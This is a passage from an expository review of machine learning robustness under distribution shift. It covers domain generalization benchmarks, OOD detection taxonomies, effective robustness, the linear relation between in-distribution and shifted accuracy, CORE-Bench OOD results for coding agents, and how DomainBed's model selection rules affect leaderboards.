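In the preceding five pages of their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues criticize such benchmarks. The test domain in domain generalization is supposed to stay unknown, but anyone who measures performance on it learns something about it. They therefore call benchmarking domain generalization "contradictory", though they accept that researchers need some way to monitor progress. Their case study is a 2020 paper on self-challenging, a method that makes a network predict without the features it has relied on most. The paper compares several ways of choosing which features to drop. On PACS, the best one raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.9%, but Mucsányi and colleagues object that the developers chose it by looking at results on the held-out styles, which were then no longer unseen.

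Wang and Wang present the same paper, which Haohan Wang co-wrote, as a successful example of data augmentation. The two accounts are compatible, since the slides show better accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification and the textbook's objection is to the use of PACS. Still, students who saw only the slides would learn a very different lesson about the method from students who read only the textbook.

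Benchmarks have their largest role in Wang and Wang's slides. Wang and Wang observe that researchers usually study robustness on benchmarks built by the research community, citing pairs such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. They then ask whether any two datasets could serve as such a pair and answer "maybe not," because nobody would expect a model trained on handwritten digits to classify clothes.

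They go on to define a suitable pair. The same rule must connect inputs to labels in both datasets, while the training data also contain a second rule that happens to give the same answers. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, for example, a green background predicts "dog" as well as the animal's shape does. Under several assumptions, the error on the new data then has, with high probability, this upper limit:

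test error ≤ training error + φ + c(θ)

Here φ depends on the number of examples and the range of models considered, and c(θ) is the part of the model's training accuracy that comes from the second rule. The slides start with a few benchmark pairs and end with a definition that also covers pairs nobody has collected yet, provided that the right answers stay the same.

Benchmarks have a smaller role in the NeurIPS tutorial. Its abstract begins with failures, such as image models that used the height of patients' shoulders to classify X-rays of people with COVID-19. The tutorial covers available benchmarks alongside a formal framework, research trends and recommended practices. Its scope is narrow because it concentrates on one mechanism, not because it follows a benchmark suite.

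### How datasets can shape headings about methods

A survey's taxonomy can reflect which datasets are available even if it names none of them. If a dataset labels the source of every image, researchers can design methods that use those labels and try to beat earlier scores, so papers on such methods accumulate. A survey writer then groups these papers under their own heading. Researchers write fewer papers about kinds of shift that have no dataset, so those kinds may never get a heading.

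Liu and colleagues note that domain generalization has good benchmarks and that most work on it is in computer vision. They included only a selection of its methods to keep their survey balanced across fields.

Wang and Wang's slides contain a more direct example. After summarizing DomainBed's finding about ordinary training, they discuss Ye and colleagues, who analyzed the datasets and found two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs. In correlation shift, the relationship between a feature and the label changes, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. Methods that alter training images to make them harder did best on diversity shift, and methods that give hard examples more weight did best on correlation shift. No earlier method did best on both, but Wang and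 Wang report that their own combination of the two approaches did.

These two categories came from studying benchmarks, but they apply more widely. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses them for tabular data, which DomainBed does not contain.

Sometimes the category comes first and the data follow. Yu and colleagues give an example from the paper that introduced invariant risk minimization. E is a number that differs between environments, and N(0, E²) means random noise with mean 0 and variance E²:

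X_inv = N(0, E²)

Y = X_inv + N(0, E²)

X_sp = Y + N(0, 1)

X_inv causes Y, and Y causes X_sp. If a researcher predicts Y from X_inv alone, the right coefficient is 1 in every environment. If they use X_sp alone, the right coefficient is 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 when E is 1 and 0.95 when E is 3, so a model fitted in one environment is wrong in the next. The test's designers chose a kind of change to study and wrote three equations to produce it. Anyone can do the same for a change that equations can express, although Liu and colleagues caution that simulated shifts may not correspond to real ones.

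OpenOOD also came after a taxonomy, which appeared in a survey of out-of-distribution detection that covers five tasks. Jingkang Yang led both the survey and the suite. The first version of OpenOOD appeared a year after the survey, with benchmarks for three of the five tasks.

### Testing one taxonomy against its datasets

Yang and colleagues name an example benchmark for each task in their survey, so we can test whether the available datasets determined their taxonomy. They separate the tasks by whether the change affects an input's appearance or its class, whether the familiar data contain one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it trains first and receives new data later or sees everything at once. If the datasets had determined this taxonomy, one would expect most categories to have their own dataset and forms of change without a dataset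 to be missing.

| Category | What the system should find | Example benchmark in the survey | Dataset made for this purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Familiar objects that look wrong | MVTec-AD, photographs of industrial products | Yes |
| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | Anything outside one familiar class | One MNIST digit against the other nine | No |
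| Multi-class novelty detection | Anything outside several familiar classes | Six MNIST digits against the other four | No |
| Open-set recognition | The same, while also classifying familiar inputs | The same six digits against the same four | No |
| OOD detection | Usually the same as in open-set recognition | CIFAR-10 against other datasets, such as SVHN | No |
| Outlier detection | Odd items in a collection seen all at once | One MNIST digit with a few others mixed in | No |
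| Contextual anomalies (left out) | Values that are odd only in their context | None | |
| Collective anomalies (left out) | Items that are odd only as a group | None | |

Only one of the six categories in the survey has a dataset made for it. Four others use the same handwritten digits, divided in different ways. So for most of its taxonomy, the survey distinguishes tasks in principle and improvises a test for each, contrary to the worry that existing benchmarks determine the categories.

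The line between open-set recognition and OOD detection is an exception. Yang and colleagues state that the two fields tackle the same problem. The first difference they mention is that open-set recognition benchmarks are built from one dataset and OOD detection benchmarks from several. They add that open-set recognition discourages extra training data and that OOD detection includes a wider range of tasks. The survey still gives each field its own section, and its table lists about 85 papers for OOD detection and 28 for open-set recognition. Different ways of building benchmarks thus help keep one problem under two headings. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and Hendrycks (2021) also complain that researchers have studied these fields independently despite their shared concepts.

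The two categories at the bottom of the table, contextual and collective anomalies, fit the prediction loosely. A temperature of 30°C, for example, is a contextual anomaly in Oslo in January but not in Madrid in July. Yang and colleagues leave out both categories and concentrate on single odd items, which they consider popular in practice and sufficient for explaining how the tasks differ. They do not cite a lack of data as a reason. They describe collective anomalies as common in data mining, so examples must exist outside the image datasets this survey mostly uses.

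A less visible gap is in the coverage of systems that should refuse any input unlike their training data, even when its class is familiar. Yang and colleagues say such caution may be sensible in medical image classification. They give this kind of detection one paragraph and no example benchmark, then return to detecting new classes, which they call the mainstream of the field.

### Easier comparison and unequal coverage

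Standard tests make a large literature manageable. Yang and colleagues sort about 200 papers in a single table, so a reader can quickly see which ones address the same task. Shared datasets also help because researchers use the names of settings inconsistently. Mucsányi and colleagues advise readers to compare methods by the data, labels and other resources each method uses, not by the setting its authors claim. If two teams train on photographs, paintings and cartoons from PACS and test on its sketches, a reader can compare their data even if only one team calls the task domain generalization.

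The drawback is clearest in the coverage of tabular data, such as hospital records or loan applications. Liu and colleagues give image datasets three categories and a large table, but they give tabular data one paragraph and cover text, graphs and program code together in another. Yu and colleagues call tabular datasets underexplored, but four people worked on both surveys, so the two are not independent evidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who worked on neither, make the same complaint in 2026 and describe tabular data as the most common kind of data in practice.

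This gap in data types is also a gap in types of shift. Yu and colleagues write that covariate shift dominates in image and text data, whereas WhyShift found concept shift in tabular data, which they attribute to unrecorded variables. A reader who meets mostly image datasets will therefore see few natural examples of concept shift. New datasets don't necessarily fix this imbalance. Dimitriadis and colleagues built tests for tabular data by cutting connected regions out of existing datasets and using them as test data, but these tests cover only diversity shift. They left correlation shift for later because it would require more careful experimental design.

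Shifts that a model itself causes get even less space. Neither this feedback nor strategic behaviour, which the Technion seminar covers together, appears in the main headings of the surveys by Liu et al., Yang et al. and Yu et al., or in those of the textbook's chapter on OOD generalization. These works may discuss feedback under another heading, but a student who used the main headings as a checklist would miss it.

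Other parts of these works count against the idea that space simply follows datasets. The textbook has 29 pages on how to make a model use the right features and another 29 on adversarial attacks, compared with its four on suites. Yu and colleagues devote one of their three main parts to properties that researchers can study without test data. One such property is stability, which asks how far the data would have to move before a model became unacceptably bad:

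I_t = the smallest D_KL(Q ‖ P_tr) for which E_Q[loss] ≥ t

P_tr is the training distribution, Q is any other distribution, D_KL measures how much the two differ, and t is the highest average loss the user will tolerate. The measure requires the user to choose t but not to list possible shifts.

The works support the claimed drawback for tabular data and feedback, but much less for the general structure of the field. They also don't show that missing datasets caused the unequal coverage. Images may have both more datasets and more space in surveys because more researchers study images.

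The 2026 taxonomy for reinforcement learning suggests a way to limit the work involved. It first sets out the combinations of component and situation in which a shift could occur. For changes between training and evaluation, it reorganizes results from existing benchmarks under these categories. For changes during learning, it reports new experiments in Gridworld, a simple simulated environment that allows control over when each change happens and what it affects. It also recommends limiting claims about robustness to the conditions tested.

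## Experiments on whether robustness carries over from one shift to another

A student who sees a model cope well with artificial fog may conclude that it will cope with other changes too. This could mean that the model will be about as accurate under an untested change, or only that it will still outperform the models it beat in the fog. Experiments since 2020, mostly on image classifiers, provide evidence on both claims and show that a model's accuracy and rank do not always carry over together.

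### From synthetic to natural shifts

Before they could compare shifts, Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The other model is more accurate on both test sets, yet it loses far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is the difference between a model's accuracy on the shifted images and the accuracy that its ordinary score would predict:

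ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

The function β is the trend among 78 standard ImageNet models, which use no special technique for robustness. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The study also included 86 models that use such techniques and 30 trained on much more data.

For natural shifts, the team used seven sets of unmodified images. One was ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to artificial corruptions (r = 0.24) and practically not at all with robustness to adversarial attacks (r = −0.05). Extra training data helped most, but not reliably. One network trained on 300 million images reduced the drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another trained on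 the same collection was slightly below the trend.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion after testing other natural shifts. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to compare real blur with ImageNet-C's artificial blur, and every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. On ImageNet-R's cartoons and other renditions, combining two forms of data augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. AugMix layers simple operations such as shifting an image, while DeepAugment sends each image through a second network and randomly disturbs that network's calculations.

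The two teams agree on the ImageNet-R result, where Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination. The teams disagree about how much weight it deserves against the lack of progress on sets such as ImageNet-V2.

The same techniques did little for some other shifts. In StreetView StoreFronts, ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of familiar shops and 56.7% of French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On DeepFashion Remixed, the techniques improved scores on changed images about as much as their scores on ordinary images would predict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly weakens a network's reliance on texture, whereas French shops differ in their architecture. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore some evidence that a network will handle blurry photographs, and perhaps cartoons, but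 very little evidence that it will handle shops in another country.

### Training images that resemble the test

ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on its 15 corruptions, but a technique can produce images that resemble one of them without applying it. Overlaying shifted copies of a photograph, for instance, creates an effect a little like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that networks trained on such geometric alterations did better on motion blur, despite not training on it.

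To measure this resemblance, they ran images through a network before and after each alteration and recorded the average change in the network's features. They defined the distance between an augmentation technique and a corruption as the gap between the corruption's average effect and the closest effect among many samples of the technique. They used the closest sample because a network needs only a few relevant training examples to handle a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

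The team then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled the alterations used in their training.

If much of the augmentation techniques' success on ImageNet-C comes from their resemblance to its corruptions, their gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their severity so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentation techniques performed. The table gives average error rates in percent and each technique's gain over ordinary training in percentage points. Unlike the mCE, these error rates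 are not divided by AlexNet's.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
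| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation technique lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost almost all of its advantage, while AutoAugment, which uses a broader mixture of alterations, kept about two thirds of a small gain. The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, because five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline.

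Even the new results depend on which corruptions are included. If two of the ten, a kind of blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, had been left out, the error would have been 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. A student who tested only the remaining eight would conclude that neither technique helps.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) tests models on pictures generated by a diffusion model instead of the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C. AugMix, DeepAugment and two other techniques all lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C, but on the generated pictures they did about as well as ordinary training or worse.

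Mintun and colleagues think resemblance might also explain why the two earlier teams disagreed, since each compared different synthetic changes with different natural ones. They did not test this on real-world images, but it fits the results, because artificial blur looks like real blur while no standard augmentation produces anything like French architecture.

### The linear relation between familiar and shifted accuracy

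The trend β in the definition of effective robustness turned out to be remarkably regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and studied the relation as follows:

1. They trained many models on one distribution and varied the design, the settings, the length of training and the amount of data.
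2. They measured each model's accuracy on familiar test data and on shifted data.
3. They plotted each model as a point, with familiar accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and rescaled both axes with the probit function.
4. They fitted a straight line to the points.

The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b

where ID stands for in-distribution, a is the slope and b the offset. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where an extra point is hard to gain. On the original scale, the trend would usually bend.

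Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the offset is 0. A model with 90% familiar accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so the line predicts an accuracy of 81.5% on the shifted data. If the model reached 86.5% instead, its effective robustness would be the difference, five points.

The table shows how well straight lines fit the data. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line explains.

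| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after pre-training on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 0.536 |

On Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour slides, there was no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the hospitals used in training and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

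Where a line fits well, a student can use it to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, and the model that is most accurate on familiar data is probably the best choice for both. The line also sets a fair standard for new techniques. If a technique raises accuracy on new satellite images only by as much as the line predicts, it has improved the classifier but not specifically its robustness.

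A change can move a model above the line while making it less accurate on shifted data. In the example with a slope of 0.7, a two-class model with 98% familiar accuracy should reach about 92% on the shifted data. If someone replaces half of its answers with coin tosses, its familiar accuracy falls to 74% and its shifted accuracy to 71%. The line predicts only 67% shifted accuracy for a model with 74% familiar accuracy, so the altered model has gained almost four points of effective robustness. Real techniques can have a milder version of this problem. On one set of video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same network without the technique. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change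 in shifted accuracy that a technique causes.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the relation. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with direction θ, a vector of length 1, has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ, and moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. Here β is a number, unlike the trend function above. The new accuracy satisfies

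Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero for each classifier.

The argument fails if someone chooses Δ after looking at the classifiers, because the last term can then be large and differ between classifiers. ImageNet-A comes close to this case because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues reported that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 performed near chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

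Gaussian noise is an exception for a different reason. The model requires the shifted data to vary in the same directions and proportions as the original data, but ordinary noise does not vary the way photographs do. When Miller and colleagues generated noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, though they do not claim that real photographs form two round clusters, as the model assumes.

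### When better familiar accuracy doesn't help

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a wider range of data in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* and found that the line was only one of several patterns. They took nine types of network already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on other datasets, and evaluated more than 31,000 resulting networks on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data. The datasets came from DomainNet, PACS, WILDS and other collections.

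For some pairs, shifted accuracy rose linearly with familiar accuracy. For others, networks with nearly the same familiar accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, all the networks failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies showed no clear relationship. The team never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as familiar accuracy rose. They concluded that improving familiar accuracy was still a good strategy, though often not enough.

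In theory, a model's accuracy on shifted data can fall as its accuracy on familiar data rises. Suppose 95% of cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand, and these proportions are reversed in the new photographs. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on familiar data and 5% on the new data, while one that uses only the animal might score 85% on both. Relying more on the background therefore raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on the new data.

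Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such reversals also occur in commonly used datasets. On Camelyon17, they took ten trained networks, retrained only the last layer of each, and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. In many cases, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar hospitals up to a point and then fell.

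The team attributes the different findings to earlier studies having sampled too narrow a range of models. When they plotted only the ordinary models from the end of training, with all ten networks in one graph, the fall disappeared. The graph showed only the vertical pattern that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, in which models have similar accuracy on familiar data but varied accuracy on shifted data. Testing many network designs does not guarantee variety, because different designs often rely on the same features.

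Teney and colleagues found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background changes between training and test data. These results disprove the claim that better accuracy on familiar data never hurts accuracy on shifted data. They can't show how often it does, because some of the datasets contain strong shortcuts and the clearest pattern on Camelyon17 came from models that the researchers had deliberately made different from one another.

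Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which do not help identify the right answer, can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. They also proved that a linear classifier's error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions. Students who use only clean benchmark data might therefore see a more regular relation between the two accuracies than practitioners do.

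A rising line also gives little evidence about whether models rely on shortcuts. If cows stand on grass in both the training photographs and the new ones, a model that uses the grass will do well on both and can lie on the same line as a model that recognizes the animal. This is the problem with the "misspecified" benchmarks that Stanford HAI describes. The FMoW line is good evidence about later satellite images of the same regions, but not about what would happen if a correlation that held in both periods broke.

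### Predicting accuracy under a new shift

Wenzel and colleagues compared how well several scores predict how models rank in accuracy on shifted data. Among the scores that need only one dataset, accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images also predicted the ranking well, but it added little once the researchers had accounted for accuracy on familiar data. They used 17 types of corruption from the ImageNet-C paper, so this is direct evidence against treating accuracy on those corruptions as a general measure of robustness.

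Accuracy on other naturally shifted data predicted robustness better than any of these. For example, the results of a network trained on photographs when tested on paintings and cartoons would help predict its results on sketches. A second real dataset is therefore probably more useful than 15 artificial corruptions of the first for a project with limited computing time. This advice helps less when the shift is unlike any available dataset.

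Other methods, such as average thresholded confidence, use unlabelled data from the new setting. *ODP-Bench* tests ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and its 29 datasets. It scores each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true performance. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

This result is discouraging because these prediction methods start with more information than the student, who has no data from the new setting. Earlier research had mostly tested them on synthetic corruptions, so students who read only those papers would have had good reason to trust the methods.

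### Accuracy and rankings

Where a rising line fits well, the order of the models mostly carries over even though their accuracy does not. In the averages that Wenzel and colleagues report, all nine network types did much worse on shifted data but stayed in almost the same order. The best type's error rose from 10.1% on familiar data to 36.4% on shifted data, and the worst type's rose from 14.5% to 44.3%.

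That average doesn't show how much results differ between individual shifts. Wenzel and colleagues found that among networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data, the ranking on shifted data seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. A lecturer could correctly teach that one design is more robust on average, and a student could still find the opposite on a particular dataset.

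In the corruption experiment by Mintun and colleagues, rankings also stayed mostly stable, with some changes. Across the table's eight rows, the rank correlation between errors on ImageNet-C and on the new corruptions is 0.88, although the techniques lost between about a third and seven eighths of their gains. DeepAugment combined with AugMix stayed first, and ordinary training stayed last. But Patch Gaussian, which had beaten AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, was 0.9 points behind it on the new corruptions. A leaderboard may therefore identify a generally strong technique but still misrank two that students are choosing between.

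In a recent test of AI agents, accuracy carried over to a new set of tasks, but the agents' ranking did not. CORE-Bench measures whether an agent, a language model that can use software tools, can reproduce a research paper's results from its code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then built CORE-Bench OOD to test whether near-perfect scores would survive a change of academic field. The 39 tasks in the corrected benchmark come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Of the 19 tasks in the new suite, ten come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science, which the original benchmark already covered.

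The same 12 agents attempted both suites. All used OpenAI's Codex CLI, with different settings and models ranging from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Their average accuracy was 94.0% on the corrected benchmark and 90.8% on the new suite. Two agents solved all 19 new tasks, and the worst solved 16. This suggests that a high score can carry over to conditions outside the original test.

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.07, but we can learn little about the agents from this because the differences between their scores are too uncertain to rank them reliably. The agents all scored close to the maximum, and a single task in the new suite is worth 5.3 points. An agent that solved 17 of the 19 tasks has a score of 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.6% to 97.1%.

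The physics tasks are also new only relative to the original benchmark. The models' training data probably included code from physics and engineering, whereas a network trained only on the Camelyon17 slides has had no examples from the new hospital. The new suite also keeps the type of task the same. In the original fields, changing the program that connects the model to its tools had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4, at its medium setting, solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent. A good result across fields therefore does not imply a good result with different software.

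### How the choice of shifts limits the evidence

Researchers chose every "new" shift in these experiments. Taori and colleagues picked their natural shifts because other researchers had used them extensively and they were concrete examples of changes that models should handle. They warn that solving all of them would probably still leave others. The 172 pairs in the study by Wenzel and colleagues come from public datasets with matching classes, so they can't include a new kind of object or a change that the model itself causes. The pairs aren't a random sample of the changes that occur in deployment, so the share with a rising line doesn't estimate how often robustness carries over in use.

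Testing on datasets such as WILDS and ImageNet-A can make transfer look worse than it is, because their builders looked for data that models handled badly. Testing on datasets such as ImageNet-V2 tends to make transfer look better than it is, because their builders copied an existing procedure and so kept much of the original data's character. The size of the natural shift in ImageNet-V2 is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis which estimates that correcting for statistical bias in how its builders selected images would reduce the accuracy drop from 11–14% to 3.6%.

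CORE-Bench OOD shows how later editing can affect a result. From 30 candidate tasks, the team removed 12, edited eight and added six. They then removed five more after examining tasks that the 12 agents had failed. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but reviewing only failed tasks tends to raise the scores, because faulty tasks that agents happened to pass remain in the suite.

Mintun and colleagues reduced this kind of bias by selecting corruptions with a fixed rule. They also propose using separate sets of corruptions for tuning and testing, as researchers already do with images. They argue that ImageNet-C's own tuning corruptions are unsuitable for this because they are too similar to the test corruptions. Still, the team wrote all 30 candidate corruptions themselves and made sure people could recognize the results. Every candidate altered the appearance of a photograph without changing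 the country, viewpoint or object shown.

A stricter test would fix the models and the predictions first, then have people who had seen neither collect data from the next hospital or the next year, so that no one could choose a shift to suit the result. The collectors would still have to decide where to look and what to label, so the test could still miss a change that nobody had recognized as relevant.

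## Experiments on how test rules and training data change the score

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that ordinary training reaches 85.7% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. That figure depends on the algorithm, how they chose one network from the many they trained, and what data that network had learned from before PACS. Changing either of the last two can reorder the methods on a leaderboard.

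### Three rules for choosing a model

A researcher usually trains many networks with different hyperparameters and keeps the one that does best on held-out data resembling the test data. In domain generalization, such data should not be available, because the test domain is supposed to be unknown. DomainBed therefore implements three selection rules. If sketches are the test domain, they work as follows:

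- Training-domain validation: the researcher sets aside 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, pools them, and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that sketches follow a distribution similar to that of the training styles.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation: for each hyperparameter setting, the researcher trains three networks, each without one of the three training styles, and tests each on the style it lacked. The setting with the best average wins, and the researcher retrains with it on all three styles. This assumes that all the styles, including sketches, come from one common distribution over domains.
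- Test-domain validation: the researcher keeps the network that does best on a set of labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle method and do not consider it valid for benchmarking. They include it for studying algorithms that come without a selection rule, and they limit it to 20 looks at the sketches per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting.

Each selection rule is an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm incomplete if its developers do not specify a rule.

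The rule can decide which algorithm wins. In an invented example, algorithms A and B each have two hyperparameter settings, and for simplicity each setting has the same accuracy on sketches in validation as in the final test.

| | Held-out images of the training styles | Left-out training styles, average | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, setting 1 | 95% | 74% | 70% |
| A, setting 2 | 92% | 78% | 74% |
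| B, setting 1 | 96% | 77% | 66% |
| B, setting 2 | 90% | 75% | 80% |

The networks are the same under all three validation methods. Training-domain validation picks setting 1 for both algorithms, so A beats B by 70% to 66%. Leave-one-domain-out validation picks setting 2 for A and setting 1 for B, so A wins by 74% to 66%. Test-domain validation picks setting 2 for both, so B wins by 80% to 74%.

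The most misleading comparison would mix the rules. If someone tuned B on sketches and compared its score with a published score for A under training-domain validation, B would appear to lead by ten points, although its lead is at most six when both algorithms follow the same rule. Before DomainBed, many papers did not describe how hyperparameters were chosen, so readers could not rule out this kind of comparison.

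### Ordinary training against specialized algorithms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared ERM (ordinary training on the pooled data) with the best published results they could find. ERM scored higher on all four datasets under training-domain validation: 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home and 98.0% against 97.2% on Rotated MNIST.

This comparison was not quite fair to the older methods. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network than DomainBed, which also augments its training images. For example, it turns 10% of them grey, which probably helps with colourless sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some competing methods might beat ERM with the same advantages.

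The stronger evidence comes from the DomainBed runs, in which every algorithm had the same network, augmentation and search budget. The table gives the average accuracy over DomainBed's seven datasets for four of the nine algorithms in the first version. CORAL and MMD are designed to make a network's features statistically similar in every domain, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains.

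| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any of the rules. The same was true of the 14 algorithms in the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at ICLR 2021.

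IRM also overtakes ERM in the table, going from a point behind under training-domain validation to slightly ahead under test-domain validation, and rises from eighth to second among the nine algorithms. Almost all of IRM's relative gain comes from Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label changes in the test domain. Networks that rely on colour do well on held-out digits from the training domains, so training-domain validation tends to pick networks that fail in the test domain. Selection on the test domain raised IRM's accuracy on this dataset from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ERM's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM is still ahead by almost two points on average. A student who saw only the seven-dataset average might conclude that IRM is better for photographs, even though its advantage comes from Colored MNIST and depends on using labelled test data for selection.

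### Later challenges to the ERM result

Several newer methods have beaten the 2020 ERM baseline by more than a percentage point. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists results for five DomainBed datasets, excluding the two made of digits. ERM averages 64.2% with a ResNet-50. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of its training, reaches 66.9%. Combining SWAD with MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those it started with, gives 68.1%.

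Teterwak and colleagues then improved ERM without using the domain labels in its objective. They trained for longer, retrained on the validation images once these were no longer needed for validation, started from better weights and averaged the parameters during training. The resulting method, ERM++, reached 68.9%.

Whether this restores the original finding depends on what counts as ordinary training. ERM++ still minimizes average error on the pooled data, but its score falls to 65.9% without parameter averaging, the idea behind SWAD. With weaker starting weights, it reaches 67.6%, slightly below the combination of SWAD and MIRO. The original claim that no algorithm clearly beats ERM holds for the algorithms and training recipe of 2020. The more lasting lesson is that a new method should be compared with a baseline tuned with equal care.

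Even the baseline's score varies between papers. ERM scores 85.7% on PACS in the first DomainBed paper and 83.8% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). A new method that scored 85% would beat only the second figure, so a student should rerun ERM alongside the new method instead of copying ERM's score from a paper.

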